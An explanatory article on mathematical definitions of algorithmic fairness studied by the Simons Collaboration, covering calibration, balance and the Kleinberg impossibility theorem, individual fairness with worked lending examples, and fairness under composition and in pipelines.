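# Fairness Definitions Studied by the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness

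## The collaboration and the conflict between group fairness criteria

The Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness is a group of theoretical computer scientists who seek mathematical foundations for fairness in algorithms. They study programs that help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail or which patients a clinic treats first, and they look for definitions of "fair" exact enough to prove things about. Omer Reingold of Stanford University directs the group. The Simons Foundation, a private foundation in New York that funds mathematics and the sciences, announced the collaboration in June 2020 in *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness*. Work began in January 2021. According to the foundation's 2021 article *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness*, 13 principal investigators share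 $2 million a year for four years, with a possible extension to seven. They hold weekly seminars and monthly meetings, and since 2022 they have also met each February for an annual meeting. The foundation's *The Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* page lists the next annual meeting for 4 and 5 February 2027, which would fall in the grant's seventh year.

The best-known definitions are older than the grant. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Reingold and Richard Zemel defined individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the task at hand face similar probabilities of each decision. Pitassi later became one of the collaboration's principal investigators, as did Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University, who published the theorem at the centre of this section with two co-authors in 2016. Multicalibration, which requires trustworthy probabilities in each of a large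 collection of overlapping groups, already had its name when the Sloan Foundation (2020) gave Dwork a grant to work on it. The collaboration's own contribution is mostly later work. In a survey talk summarised on the Simons Foundation's *2024 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* page, Reingold gave the most prominence to the theory that the collaboration's members have since built around multicalibration.

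In 2018 one researcher gave a conference tutorial on 21 definitions of fairness, and Reingold told the Simons Foundation that the number had grown since. He does not want to reduce them to one. He points out that cryptography also needs many notions of secrecy, because a cipher may keep a message from an eavesdropper and still fail against an attacker who can trick the owner into decrypting other messages. Reingold likens the study of fairness to cryptography in the 1980s, when good work existed but many basic notions were still missing. He wants the definitions of fairness sorted into families, so that an insight about one helps with others in the same family. He names two difficulties. The first is that definitions conflict, which forces trade-offs. The second is composition, the combination of several decisions or decision-makers into one system, because parts that are each fair can discriminate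 once they interact.

### The group criteria on a lending example

The conflict between definitions drew public attention in 2016, when the news site ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate a defendant's chance of re-arrest. ProPublica reported that the program overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated the risk of white defendants. Other analysts responded that a given score corresponded to the same re-arrest rate in both groups. The two findings do not contradict each other, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explained why by stating each side's idea of fairness as a separate condition.

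A bank loan is a simpler example than a court decision. Suppose 1,400 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the bank knows only whether each applicant has a steady income. In both groups, 70% of the applicants with a steady income would repay, and none of the others would. The bank uses a *predictor*, a function that gives each person a score between 0 and 1, which the bank treats as the probability that the person will repay. The predictor gives 0.7 to everyone with a steady income and 0 to everyone else.

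| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with score 0.7 | 1,000 (700 would repay) | 400 (280 would repay) |
| Applicants with score 0 | 400 (none would repay) | 1,000 (none would repay) |
| Share who would repay | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average score of repayers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average score of defaulters | 0.3 | 0.075 |

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs. The base rates here are 0.5 and 0.2. The criteria that follow are all forms of *group fairness*, which means each requires some average to be equal across a few named groups.

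*Statistical parity* requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate. If the bank lends to everyone with a score of 0.7, it accepts 71% of group 1 and 29% of group 2, so parity fails. The corresponding requirement for scores is that the two groups have the same average.

*Calibration* means that, within each group, a fraction v of the people with score v have the outcome. The bank's predictor meets this criterion, since 700 of 1,000 and 280 of 400 are both 70%. Kleinberg and colleagues defend calibration because, without it, a score of 0.7 could mean a 75% chance of repayment in one group and 60% in the other, which would give a loan officer a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently.

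*Balance* requires that people with the same actual outcome get the same average score in every group. The predictor satisfies this for repayers, who all score 0.7, but not for defaulters. In group 1, 300 of the 700 defaulters have a steady income and so score 0.7, which makes the average for defaulters 0.3. In group 2, only 120 of 1,120 do, and the average is 0.075. A high score benefits a defaulter, so this gap may seem harmless to a bank's customers. If the score predicted re-arrest instead of repayment, however, the same figures would mean that people who will not be re-arrested have an average risk score four times as high in group 1 as in group 2. ProPublica made essentially this complaint about COMPAS, and the reply was that the scores were calibrated.

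The imbalance appears even though the bank's rule does not refer to the groups and the scores are as good as the bank's information allows, since each score equals the true repayment rate of the people who receive it.

### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the bank could not have avoided this conflict by scoring people differently. Their theorem concerns two groups, each with some people who have the outcome and some who do not. If a predictor is calibrated within both groups and satisfies both halves of balance, then either the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

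The proof adds up the scores in one group of n people with base rate b. For the people with a given score v, the scores sum to v times their number. By calibration, this is also how many of them repay. Adding these totals over all values of v shows that the group's scores sum to its number of repayers, which is bn.

Now divide the same total by outcome. There are bn repayers, with average score x, and (1 − b)n defaulters, with average score y. Dividing by n leaves

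bx + (1 − b)y = b, or y = (b / (1 − b)) · (1 − x).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so the right-hand side must be equal for both base rates. The odds of repayment, b / (1 − b), rise with b, so different base rates give different odds. The right-hand side can then be equal for both groups only if 1 − x is zero, which makes x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every repayer must score exactly 1 and every defaulter exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

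With the bank's figures, x is 0.7. The odds are 1 in group 1, so y = 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. In group 2 they are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so y = 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. These are the defaulters' averages in the table, and any other calibrated predictor that gave repayers an average of 0.7 in both groups would produce them too. The first is four times the second regardless of x, so a better predictor, with x = 0.9, lowers them to 0.1 and 0.025 without changing the ratio.

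The two exceptions are of little practical help. Perfect prediction is rare. With equal base rates, a predictor can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but the bank then learns nothing about any individual. More informative predictors may exist, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat the search for the most accurate one as a separate problem. A bank can also avoid the conflict by giving up one condition. The scores in the table satisfy calibration and balance for repayers. If the bank instead gave all 2,800 applicants a score of 0.35, the scores would satisfy both balance conditions but would not be calibrated in either group.

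Statistical parity, which requires groups to have the same average score, conflicts with the other criteria when base rates differ. It is incompatible with calibration, because calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. It is also incompatible with the two halves of balance together, unless repayers and defaulters have the same average score.

The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by a statistical model, a panel of loan officers or a judge's intuition, so an institution cannot avoid it by replacing software with human judgement. It holds even if the decision-maker knows the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of features, and whether or not those features reveal a person's group. Around the same time, Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version for yes/no predictions. When base rates differ, an imperfect rule cannot at once have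 the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and the same share of "yes" predictions that are correct in both groups.

### How far approximation helps

Kleinberg and colleagues proved in a second theorem that the conflict remains even when small errors are allowed. If a predictor satisfies all three conditions up to a relative error ε, it must resemble one of the two exceptions. Either the two groups' base rates differ by at most f(ε), or repayers' average score is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where f is a function that shrinks to zero as ε does.

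The theorem's statement leaves the size of f open, but the equation from the proof shows roughly how much a tolerance helps. Suppose calibration is exact and the tolerance applies to plain differences between averages instead of relative ones. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the gap between the defaulters' averages is 0.75 × (1 − x), where x is the average score among repayers. To reduce that gap to 0.05, the bank would need to raise x from 0.7 to 0.93. If the repayers' averages could also differ by 0.05, the bank would still need averages of about 0.92 in group 1 and 0.87 in group 2.

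With base rates of 0.5 and 0.45, the gap is only about 0.055 even at x = 0.7, which many people would tolerate. The theorem therefore matters most when base rates differ widely and prediction is mediocre. Before anyone proved this, practitioners defending COMPAS against criticism had remarked that error rates are hard to equalise when base rates differ significantly.

### Whether fairness should be formalised at all

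One can accept this argument and still think that formal definitions are the wrong tool. Much of what people call unfair happens before the mathematical analysis begins, and a criterion such as calibration takes the groups, the outcome and the data as given. A predictor can therefore be perfectly calibrated to a misleading record. COMPAS, for example, predicts re-arrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on what defendants do. The bank's base rates raise a similar doubt. Katrina Ligett of the Hebrew University, a member of the collaboration, points out that a bank sees repayment only from people it has lent to, so a group may seem risky because nobody has lent to its members.

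Some of this criticism has come from speakers at the collaboration's own meetings. Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, whose background is in philosophy, asked in 2022 when a predictor may legitimately use variables that correlate with an outcome without causing it, and who gets to decide. In a talk on the Simons Foundation's *2025 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* programme, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann argued that a handful of companies set the agenda for regulation by releasing new tools and leave the public to react. Conditions on scores do not address that complaint. At the same meeting, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI pointed out that chatbots produce open-ended text for many purposes, so criteria such as equalized odds, the yes/no counterpart of balance, do not necessarily apply to them.

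The objection is strongest when a definition is used to certify a system as fair. If there are more than 20 definitions and they conflict, an institution can look for one that its system satisfies and advertise the result. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting 2022* page acknowledges that no model or definition captures the full complexity of the subject, and warns that partial ones "carry the risk of legitimizing discrimination."

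Practitioners of formal work can cite the COMPAS dispute in its defence. Before the theorem, each side could suppose that the other had made a mistake, or that a better program would satisfy both. Kleinberg and colleagues ruled out that possibility, but declined to recommend how anyone should settle the conflict. Ligett similarly describes the job as exposing trade-offs so that decision-makers are aware of them. Kleinberg says the result has since appeared in policy briefs and legislative testimony.

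Informal reasoning has also often been wrong in this area. Ligett and her co-authors modelled high schools that choose their grading policies to get students into college. In their model, adding a standardised test made the colleges' decisions more accurate, but a somewhat noisy test could widen the disparity between schools. Formal work has produced an answer to the problem of the bank's one-sided records. Ligett showed that a lender can gain by making some seemingly risky loans just to learn whether they are risky.

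These replies refute the claim that the mathematics is useless, but they do not help with the certificate. A proof that a score is calibrated for re-arrest is no reason to think that a court should predict re-arrest, and someone has to argue for that on other grounds.

Reingold accepts the formal method but has a narrower complaint about group criteria. He calls them the most commonly used family of definitions and also the weakest, because equal averages can hide very unequal treatment inside a group. Suppose the bank ignores income in group 2 and gives all 1,400 applicants a score of 0.2. The score is calibrated, since 280 of them would repay, but the 400 people with a 70% chance of repaying get the same score as the 1,000 with no chance.

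## Individual fairness: similar people, similar treatment

If the bank that scores everyone in group 2 at 0.2 lends with a probability equal to the score, an applicant with a steady income has a 70% chance of a loan in group 1 and a 20% chance in group 2. Individual fairness rules this out because it compares people instead of group averages. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which appeared at a conference in 2012, introduced the definition.

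### The definition and its linear program

The definition needs a *similarity metric* d, a function giving the distance between any two people for a particular task. A distance of 0 means that the two are alike for that purpose, and 1 is usually the largest distance. The decision rule M does not assign each person x an outcome. It assigns a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, and a random draw then settles the decision. The rule is individually fair if every pair of people x and y satisfies

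D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. The simplest choice for D is statistical distance, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability. For a yes/no decision this is just the difference between two people's chances of a yes. Applicants at distance 0.1 may have approval chances of 40% and 30%, but not 40% and 20%.

Many rules satisfy the condition, including any rule that treats everyone identically, so the decision-maker has to choose among them. A loss function L(x, a) measures how bad it is for the decision-maker to give outcome a to person x. The decision-maker then chooses the outcome probabilities that minimise the average expected loss while meeting the condition for every pair of people. Both the loss and the constraints are linear in those probabilities, so this is a linear program that a computer can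 solve in time polynomial in the number of people and outcomes.

Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the metric, in public and subject to revision, while the decision-maker keeps control of the loss function. Their motivating example is an advertising network that sorted a website's visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company used to choose the card it showed each visitor. If the network's sorting is individually fair, any choice the company bases on the segment alone is also fair, so nobody needs to trust the company.

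### Three loan applicants

Suppose a lender has three applicants, with d(a, b) = 0.1, d(b, c) = 0.3 and d(a, c) = 0.4. Approving a is worth 1 to the lender, approving b is worth −0.5 and approving c is worth −1. An unconstrained lender approves a alone and gains 1. A fair lender chooses approval probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(c) to maximise

p(a) − 0.5 · p(b) − p(c)

while keeping each pair of probabilities within the pair's distance. Raising all three by the same amount loses money, so the lender sets p(c), the costliest, to 0. That caps p(a) at 0.4. Applicant b must stay within 0.1 of a, so the cheapest choice is p(b) = p(a) − 0.1, and the value becomes 0.5 · p(a) + 0.05. This is largest at p(a) = 0.4. The lender approves the three with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0, for a value of 0.25.

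Without randomness, the lender would do even worse. The statistical distance between certain approval and certain rejection is 1, so any two applicants closer than 1 would need the same decision. The lender could approve all three and lose 0.5, or approve nobody and gain nothing. Any fixed cutoff breaks this requirement because it gives different decisions to nearly identical people on either side of the line.

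Lotteries can be hard to defend in public. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, quotes a puzzle of Dwork's about ten sentencing cases and five prison beds. People object to choosing five of the ten felons at random for prison, but they accept putting the cases in random order and having the judge fill the beds with the first five.

### How parity can hold while individuals are wronged

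Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which statistical parity holds and the outcome is still, in their words, "blatantly unfair" to individuals.

In one example, a minority steers its most talented students towards engineering, while the majority steers its most talented towards finance. A firm that ignores group membership and hires economists at equal rates from both groups gets the majority's best students and the minority's weaker ones. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, which is why the paper is titled "Fairness Through Awareness".

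In another example, a malicious firm meets its quota by deliberately picking unqualified members of the minority, then later cites their poor record as a reason to stop picking minority members. In a milder version, auditors count the minority candidates a firm interviews, but nobody checks whether it invited the strongest ones. In the last example, an advertiser shows a product to members of one group who are likely to want it and to members of the other who are not. Both groups get equal exposure, but hardly anyone in the second will respond.

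A good metric blocks all of these, because each requires the decision-maker to treat a qualified person worse than someone similar.

### When individual fairness implies parity

Dwork and colleagues worked out when individual fairness does imply parity. If each group is a pile of sand of total weight 1, spread over the possible kinds of applicant, the *earthmover distance* between the groups is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Moving weight h from x to y takes h · d(x, y) units of work.

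The theorem shows that when D is statistical distance, the gap in approval rates between the two groups under any individually fair rule is at most the earthmover distance. The largest possible gap equals this distance if no two people are more than 1 apart. Individual fairness therefore guarantees approximate parity exactly when the earthmover distance is small.

One half of the proof bounds the gap between the two groups' approval rates. A plan for moving the sand pairs weight in one group with weight in the other. Within each pair, approval chances differ by at most the pair's distance, so the two approval rates differ by at most the average distance over all pairs. The plan with the smallest average distance gives the tightest bound. For the other half, the search for the fair rule with the largest gap can be written as a linear program. Its dual is the search for the plan with the smallest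 average distance, so the largest gap equals that distance.

In the bank example, let the distance between two applicants be the difference in their chances of repaying, which is 0 for people with the same income status and 0.7 otherwise. Turning group 1 into group 2 means moving 600 of 1,400 people across a distance of 0.7, so the earthmover distance is 0.3. If the bank approves people with a steady income with probability 0.7 and rejects everyone else, the groups' approval rates are 50% and 20%, and the gap between them reaches this limit.

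### Fair affirmative action

If the groups are far apart, adding parity to the linear program can leave it with only useless solutions. Suppose the metric splits the population into two distant clusters, roughly by credit score, and a small minority lies entirely in the lower one. The lender must treat majority members of that cluster like the minority. Parity then requires the same odds for the upper cluster, so everyone has the same chance of each outcome regardless of what the lender wants. Without parity, however, a hostile lender can show the lower cluster an insulting advertisement that drives away nearly all of the minority but little of the majority.

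Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise called fair affirmative action. It maintains parity between groups and individual fairness within each group, but relaxes individual fairness between groups. The method first matches each member of the disadvantaged group to a probability distribution over members of the other group. These matches minimize total distance while together covering the other group evenly. The method then solves the linear program for the other group alone, using a loss function that also counts the disadvantaged people matched to it. Each disadvantaged person receives the treatment of a match drawn at random from their distribution.

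For the bank, the matching pairs group 2's steady earners with steady earners in group 1. It pairs each group 2 applicant without a steady income with a steady earner with probability 0.6 and with one of the other group 1 applicants with probability 0.4. Suppose the bank approves steady earners in group 1 with probability 0.7 and never approves the others. In group 2, it then approves steady earners with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.42, and both groups have an approval rate of 50%. The different treatment of applicants without a steady income breaches individual fairness by 0.3 on average over group 2. This average provably never exceeds the cost of the matching, which is also 0.3 here.

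They also suggest changing the metric. If unequal access to resources has left potential undeveloped, one can argue that the strongest members of one group are similar to the strongest members of the other, even if their test scores differ.

### What becomes of the impossibility theorem

Individual fairness requires neither calibration nor balance, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not apply to it. Individual fairness does not group people by what they later do, so a difference in base rates cannot make it unattainable. But it does not resolve ProPublica's complaint. The bank's scores of 0.7 and 0 are individually fair under the metric above but still unbalanced for defaulters.

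Individual fairness can still conflict with parity, depending on the metric. If the distance between two people is the difference in their chances of repaying a loan, it is individually fair to approve each person with a probability equal to their chance of repaying. Each group's approval rate then equals its base rate, so the metric permits a gap as large as the difference in base rates. To guarantee parity, one has to choose a metric that puts the groups closer together, and so has to argue that part of the measured difference should not count. Binns (2019) similarly argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two kinds of measure can express the same moral principles, and that they conflict when people apply them without stating their assumptions about where the unfairness comes from.

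### Who supplies the metric

Individual fairness depends on a metric for how similar two people are, which almost nobody has. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to it "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework." They argue that lenders and colleges already use metrics, such as credit scores and admission points, and should publish them. But a bad metric gives little protection. If everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, every rule counts as fair. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that someone predicting scores can manipulate individual fairness much as they can manipulate group criteria.

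Dwork and colleagues also suggest that machine learning could build part of the metric. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that this leads to a regress, because the algorithm that learns the metric would itself need a test of fairness. Eva would instead require the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. This criterion needs no metric on individuals, but the bank that gave everyone in group 2 a score of 0.2 would satisfy it, so Eva combines it with other group criteria.

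Between 2018 and 2020, before the collaboration existed, several researchers found ways to work with less than a perfect metric or a perfect guarantee.

**Sampled distances.** *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) assumes only that a panel of experts can give noisy distances, correct on average, for a random sample of pairs of people. The metric may be arbitrarily complicated. The paper's criterion, metric multifairness, requires that within each set in a large collection of sets of pairs, the average difference in treatment exceed the average distance by at most a small tolerance τ. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, but each set must make up a reasonable share of the pairs sampled.

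The guarantee holds on average over each set of pairs in the collection, so its strength depends on which sets are included. If the collection compares only two whole racial groups whose creditworthiness differs overall, a lender may still favour unqualified members of one group over qualified members of the other. A richer collection that singles out the qualified members of both groups prevents this. If the average distance between pairs in a set is ε, then for any fraction p, all but a fraction p of the pairs satisfy individual fairness up to a slack of (ε + τ)/p. With ε and τ both 0.01, at least nine in ten pairs receive predictions within 0.2 of each other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

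**Approximate fairness.** In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) assume that the metric is fully known but the learner sees only a sample of the population. A rule that is perfectly fair on the sample may be unfair to people outside it. They therefore allow a fraction α of random pairs to violate the fairness condition, and a slack of γ in the rest. They prove that this weaker property carries over from a large enough sample to the population, and give efficient algorithms for linear and logistic predictors.

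The drawback is that individuals and very small groups lose their protection. With α = 0.01, the bank could treat 14 of its 2,800 applicants unfairly relative to every other applicant and still pass.

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) builds an approximate metric from the judgements of a human arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field. People find it hard to put a number on similarity, so most of the questions ask only whether a is closer to b or to c. The method chooses one representative person r and estimates the distance between x and y as the absolute difference between their distances from r. By the triangle inequality, this estimate never exceeds the true distance, so a rule that is fair under the approximate metric is also fair under the true one. Sorting N people by distance from r takes about N log N comparisons, after which the arbiter needs to give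 only a few numerical distances.

Underestimating distances costs the lender money. In the three-applicant example, choosing applicant a as the representative recovers every distance exactly, but choosing b puts a and c 0.2 apart instead of 0.4, which lowers the lender's best value from 0.25 to 0.15. Using several representatives and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces the loss. Extending the metric to people the arbiter never saw also requires assuming that an algorithm can learn who is within a given distance of a representative.

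*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) requires only an auditor, not a numerical measure of similarity. In each round, the algorithm makes decisions about a small batch of people, and the auditor identifies one pair treated too differently, if there is one. The auditor's notion of similarity need not obey the triangle inequality or stay the same between rounds. Over T rounds, the number of rounds with a violation and the number of errors beyond those of the best rule that is fair in every round both grow roughly as the square root of T. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) extends the approach to combined feedback from several auditors.

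Both human methods are vulnerable to bias in the people they rely on. Ilvento assumes an arbiter free of *explicit* bias, but Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, replies that implicit bias is systematic, so it does not average out as random noise would.

### Whether similar treatment is what fairness means

Fleisher mainly disputes the claim that individual fairness *defines* fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but capable students can rightly complain. Rothblum and Yona had already noted that rules that give everyone the same outcome are trivially fair, and they also require a learner to come close to the accuracy of the best fair rule. This requirement answers Fleisher's objection when the decision-maker wants accuracy, but it does not help applicants to a college that would gain by turning everyone away, because the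 loss function reflects the college's interests.

Fleisher also argues that the definition is circular. Suppose two college applicants differ only in family wealth, and an algorithm gives them admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7. This violates individual fairness only if the metric ignores wealth, and someone must first have judged that wealth should not count. The best reply, implicit in *Fairness Through Awareness*, is that writing such judgements into the metric lets others dispute them. That is a good reason to use the method, but the moral judgements must still be made before the definition can be applied. Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one tool among several.

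### Equitable evaluation via elicitation

Dwork's recent work with funding from the collaboration addresses missing information, a problem that no metric can fix. Some job-seekers promote themselves and others leave out relevant skills. LinkedIn has reported that women in the United States list 11% fewer skills than men, even with similar jobs and experience. In *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation*, Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks for what is missing and lets people answer in their own style. One small neural network picks questions from a fixed, human-written list, and another estimates the probability that the person has a given skill.

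The fairness condition is *multi-accuracy*, a weaker version of multicalibration. Let f(x) be the score for an interview x, let y be 1 if the person has the skill and 0 if not, and let c(x) be the strength of some personality trait. For every trait c in a chosen collection, the average of c(x) · (f(x) − y) must be within a small ε of zero. This allows almost no correlation between the predictor's errors and these traits. In a test on leadership skill, correcting the predictor reduced the measured violation from 0.048 to 0.002, against a target of 0.01, and raised accuracy from 93.7% to 100%. Only 20% of the interviewees had the skill, so always answering "no" would have been 80% accurate. The interviewees were also simulated, by a language model that Du and colleagues had trained on professional profiles, and none of them lied.

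The 2012 condition compares two people and needs a metric but no record of who was qualified. Multi-accuracy uses such a record instead of a metric, and it protects people only on average. For example, a predictor can satisfy it while overrating half of the modest candidates by 0.3 and underrating the other half by 0.3. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that finite evidence should always be enough to demonstrate a failure of individual fairness. Under the 2012 definition, one pair of people treated too differently is enough, whereas a violation of multi-accuracy depends on the whole population.

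Du and colleagues could also assume that enough questions would reveal whether someone has the skill. This assumption brings their problem close to perfect prediction, which is an exception to the impossibility theorem. They expect the approach to help predict future events too, such as promotion within two years of hiring, but the definition would then have to allow for people whose prospects really are harder to predict.

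## Fairness when decisions are combined or made in stages

Individual fairness is defined for one rule used once. But job-seekers and borrowers face many rules, written by people who seldom consult one another. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that a system built from fair rules can be unfair. The paper assumes that everyone knows the right similarity metric for every task, so bad metrics do not cause the failures it describes.

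### Two advertisers and one slot

Suppose a web page has room for one advert, and an employer and a seller of household goods can each bid for it. Two visitors are equally suited to the job, and the employer bids for each with probability 0.8. The seller bids for the first with probability 0.9 and for the second with probability 0.3, which is fair if the metric for comparing shoppers puts them at least 0.6 apart. The seller offers more, so it wins whenever both bid. The first visitor therefore sees the job advert with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the second with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

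Dwork and Ilvento require a combined system to be fair for each task under that task's own metric. They prove that competition between any two tasks can violate this requirement if, under each metric, some pair of people is at a distance strictly between 0 and 1. For any method of breaking ties, even a random one, some individually fair rules for the two tasks become unfair when the tasks compete.

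For example, if the seller always wins when both advertisers bid, a visitor's chance of seeing the job advert is (1 − p) · q, where p is the probability that the seller bids and q is the probability that the employer bids. If q is the same for two people, any difference in p makes their chances of seeing the job advert differ. If q differs, the seller can still bid often enough for the person with the lower q to push the gap between their chances past the allowed limit.

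The effect also occurs outside auctions. If a school serves free breakfasts during its exam-preparation class, hungry students will miss the class, however fairly the school admits them. The effect can arise without bad intentions, but people can also exploit it. An employer who wants few women in a technical post could advertise a single management post so aggressively to women that they never see the technical one. Dwork and Ilvento cite real evidence from work by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker on an advert for science and technology careers. The advertiser meant the advert to be gender-neutral, but competition for certain groups' attention made its delivery uneven.

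In their repair, RandomizeThenClassify, the platform first picks a task at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and then runs only that task's rule. If the two tasks are equally likely, each visitor sees the job advert with probability 0.4. The platform can do this without changing either advertiser's rule or asking the advertisers to cooperate.

The drawback is that the slot is empty more often. In the example, the expected number of adverts shown to the two visitors falls from 1.84 to 1.4. The seller's share drops from 1.2 adverts to 0.6, while the employer's rises slightly. A platform that earns money from each advert therefore has little reason to make this change voluntarily.

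### Several chances at the same good

Rules for the same task can also be fair separately but unfair when combined. Suppose two colleges independently admit one student with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.1. The students' distance is 0.1, so each college treats them fairly. If both students apply to both colleges, their chances of getting in somewhere are 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, a gap of 0.17. With more such colleges, the gap peaks at about 0.27 when each student applies to six, and falls back below 0.1 only when each applies to at least 22.

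Dwork and Ilvento give a condition that prevents this. Suppose a set of colleges is fair when judged by admission to at least one of them, and everyone has at least a one-half chance of such admission. The system stays fair if we add another fair college that admits everyone with probability at least one half. The chance of rejection everywhere is the chance of rejection by the existing set multiplied by the chance of rejection by the new college. Each factor is at most one half, so a difference in either one contributes at most half of the allowed distance. If one student has a 0.6 chance at each of two colleges and another has a 0.5 chance at each, their chances of getting into at least one are 0.84 and 0.75, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.09. Selective colleges do not meet the condition because they give many applicants less than a one-half chance.

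It also assumes that everyone applies to the same places. Suppose two identical students each have a 20% chance of admission at any college they apply to. If one can afford a single application fee and the other can afford two, their chances of getting in somewhere are 20% and 36%.

When people need several approvals at once, the gap between their chances can widen even if those chances are high. If one student has a 90% chance of getting each of two independent approvals and another has a 50% chance of each, the gap grows from 40 percentage points for a single approval to 56 for both. Fairness may also be judged by a different metric for each approval. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that admits ten equally qualified students and an aid office that offers each of them full funding with the same probability. Two can afford to attend without aid, but the others can attend only if they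 receive it. Each office has treated the ten alike, but someone still has to decide whether academic merit or financial need is the right metric for who ends up attending.

### Choosing a fixed number of people

So far each person's result has been independent of everyone else's, but an employer with n vacancies cannot decide that way, because each acceptance leaves fewer places for the rest. Dwork and Ilvento call the task of fairly choosing exactly n people the cohort selection problem. In their simplest solution, PermuteThenClassify, the employer shuffles the candidates, applies an individually fair rule to each in turn and stops once n have passed. If the number of candidates left ever equals the number of vacancies left, the employer accepts them all.

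Suppose there is one vacancy and two candidates, whom the rule accepts with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The stronger candidate wins with probability 0.2 when going first and 0.9 when going second. The average is 0.55, against 0.45 for the weaker candidate, so the gap is still 0.1. The general proof uses the same pairing of each order with the one in which the two people swap places. The example also shows the weakness, since a rule that accepts few people leaves most vacancies to whoever is last on the list.

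The shuffle matters because real queues are not in random order. For example, friends of current employees hear about a job first. If an adversary sets the order and the employer must decide on each person immediately, the employer can still be fair if it knows how many people will come. However, Dwork and Ilvento's method for this case is no better than a lottery, because it picks n positions in the queue at random in advance.

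If the number of applicants is unknown, no selection method is fair. An employer who must fill n vacancies has to accept the first n applicants with certainty, because there might be no others. Any later applicant then has no chance, even one almost identical to someone already hired.

Quotas cause a different conflict. Suppose 20 places are open to 10 people from group A and 50 from group B, and everyone in A has five equally able counterparts in B. If half the places must go to A, all 10 of its members get in. The 50 people in B compete for the other 10 places, so their average chance is 1/5. The chances of selection for some pair of equally able people must therefore differ by at least 4/5.

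A milder quota can be fair, but how large it can be depends on how far apart the groups are. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a university has 550 places, 100 applicants who can pay and 1,000 who cannot. Matching each applicant who cannot pay to one who can gives an average distance of 0.15, so the two groups' admission rates can differ by at most 0.15. That allows about 64 paying students, compared with 50 if everyone had the same chance. If the university needs 80 paying students to balance its budget, it cannot select fairly.

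### What group averages miss

Group criteria also fail under composition, and they can signal unfairness where there is none or miss it where it exists. Dwork and Ilvento use conditional parity, which requires equally qualified members of different groups to have the same average chance of acceptance. Suppose a rule accepts everyone in one group with probability 0.75, while in another it accepts half with probability 0.5 and half with certainty. Both groups average 0.75, but after two independent attempts, the average chances of being accepted at least once are 0.9375 and 0.875, so parity fails. Yet for any two people whose chances differed, the gap is now smaller, so nobody has a new reason to complain.

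The more serious error is to conclude that a job advert is fair because it reaches men and women equally, when it misses a subgroup of women. Suppose 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women visit a site, and 20 of the women are new mothers. A seller of household goods outbids everyone for the new mothers. The employer's advert reaches 60% of the men and 60% of the other women, or 60 men and 48 women. The employer notices the shortfall and bids more for women until the advert reaches 75% of those who are not new mothers. The advert now reaches 60 men and 60 women, which satisfies parity between men and women, but it reaches none of the new mothers.

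A criterion that also covers subgroups would detect this problem only if someone had listed mothers as a subgroup. The employer's data probably do not record who is a parent, and collecting that information may be illegal. The seller may legitimately target parents. Individual fairness detects the problem without such a list, because a mother has a chance of 0 while an equally qualified woman without children has a chance of 0.75.

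### Hiring a team, then promoting from it

In a *cohort pipeline*, one stage selects a set of people and later decisions depend on who else was selected. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that two stages that are each fair can together produce unfairness without limit. For example, an employer could divide all candidates into teams and hire one team at random, so that everyone has the same chance. It could then give each person hired a score of 1 if they are on one favoured team and 0 if they are on any other. Teammates get the same score, but identical people get opposite scores if only one of them is on the favoured team.

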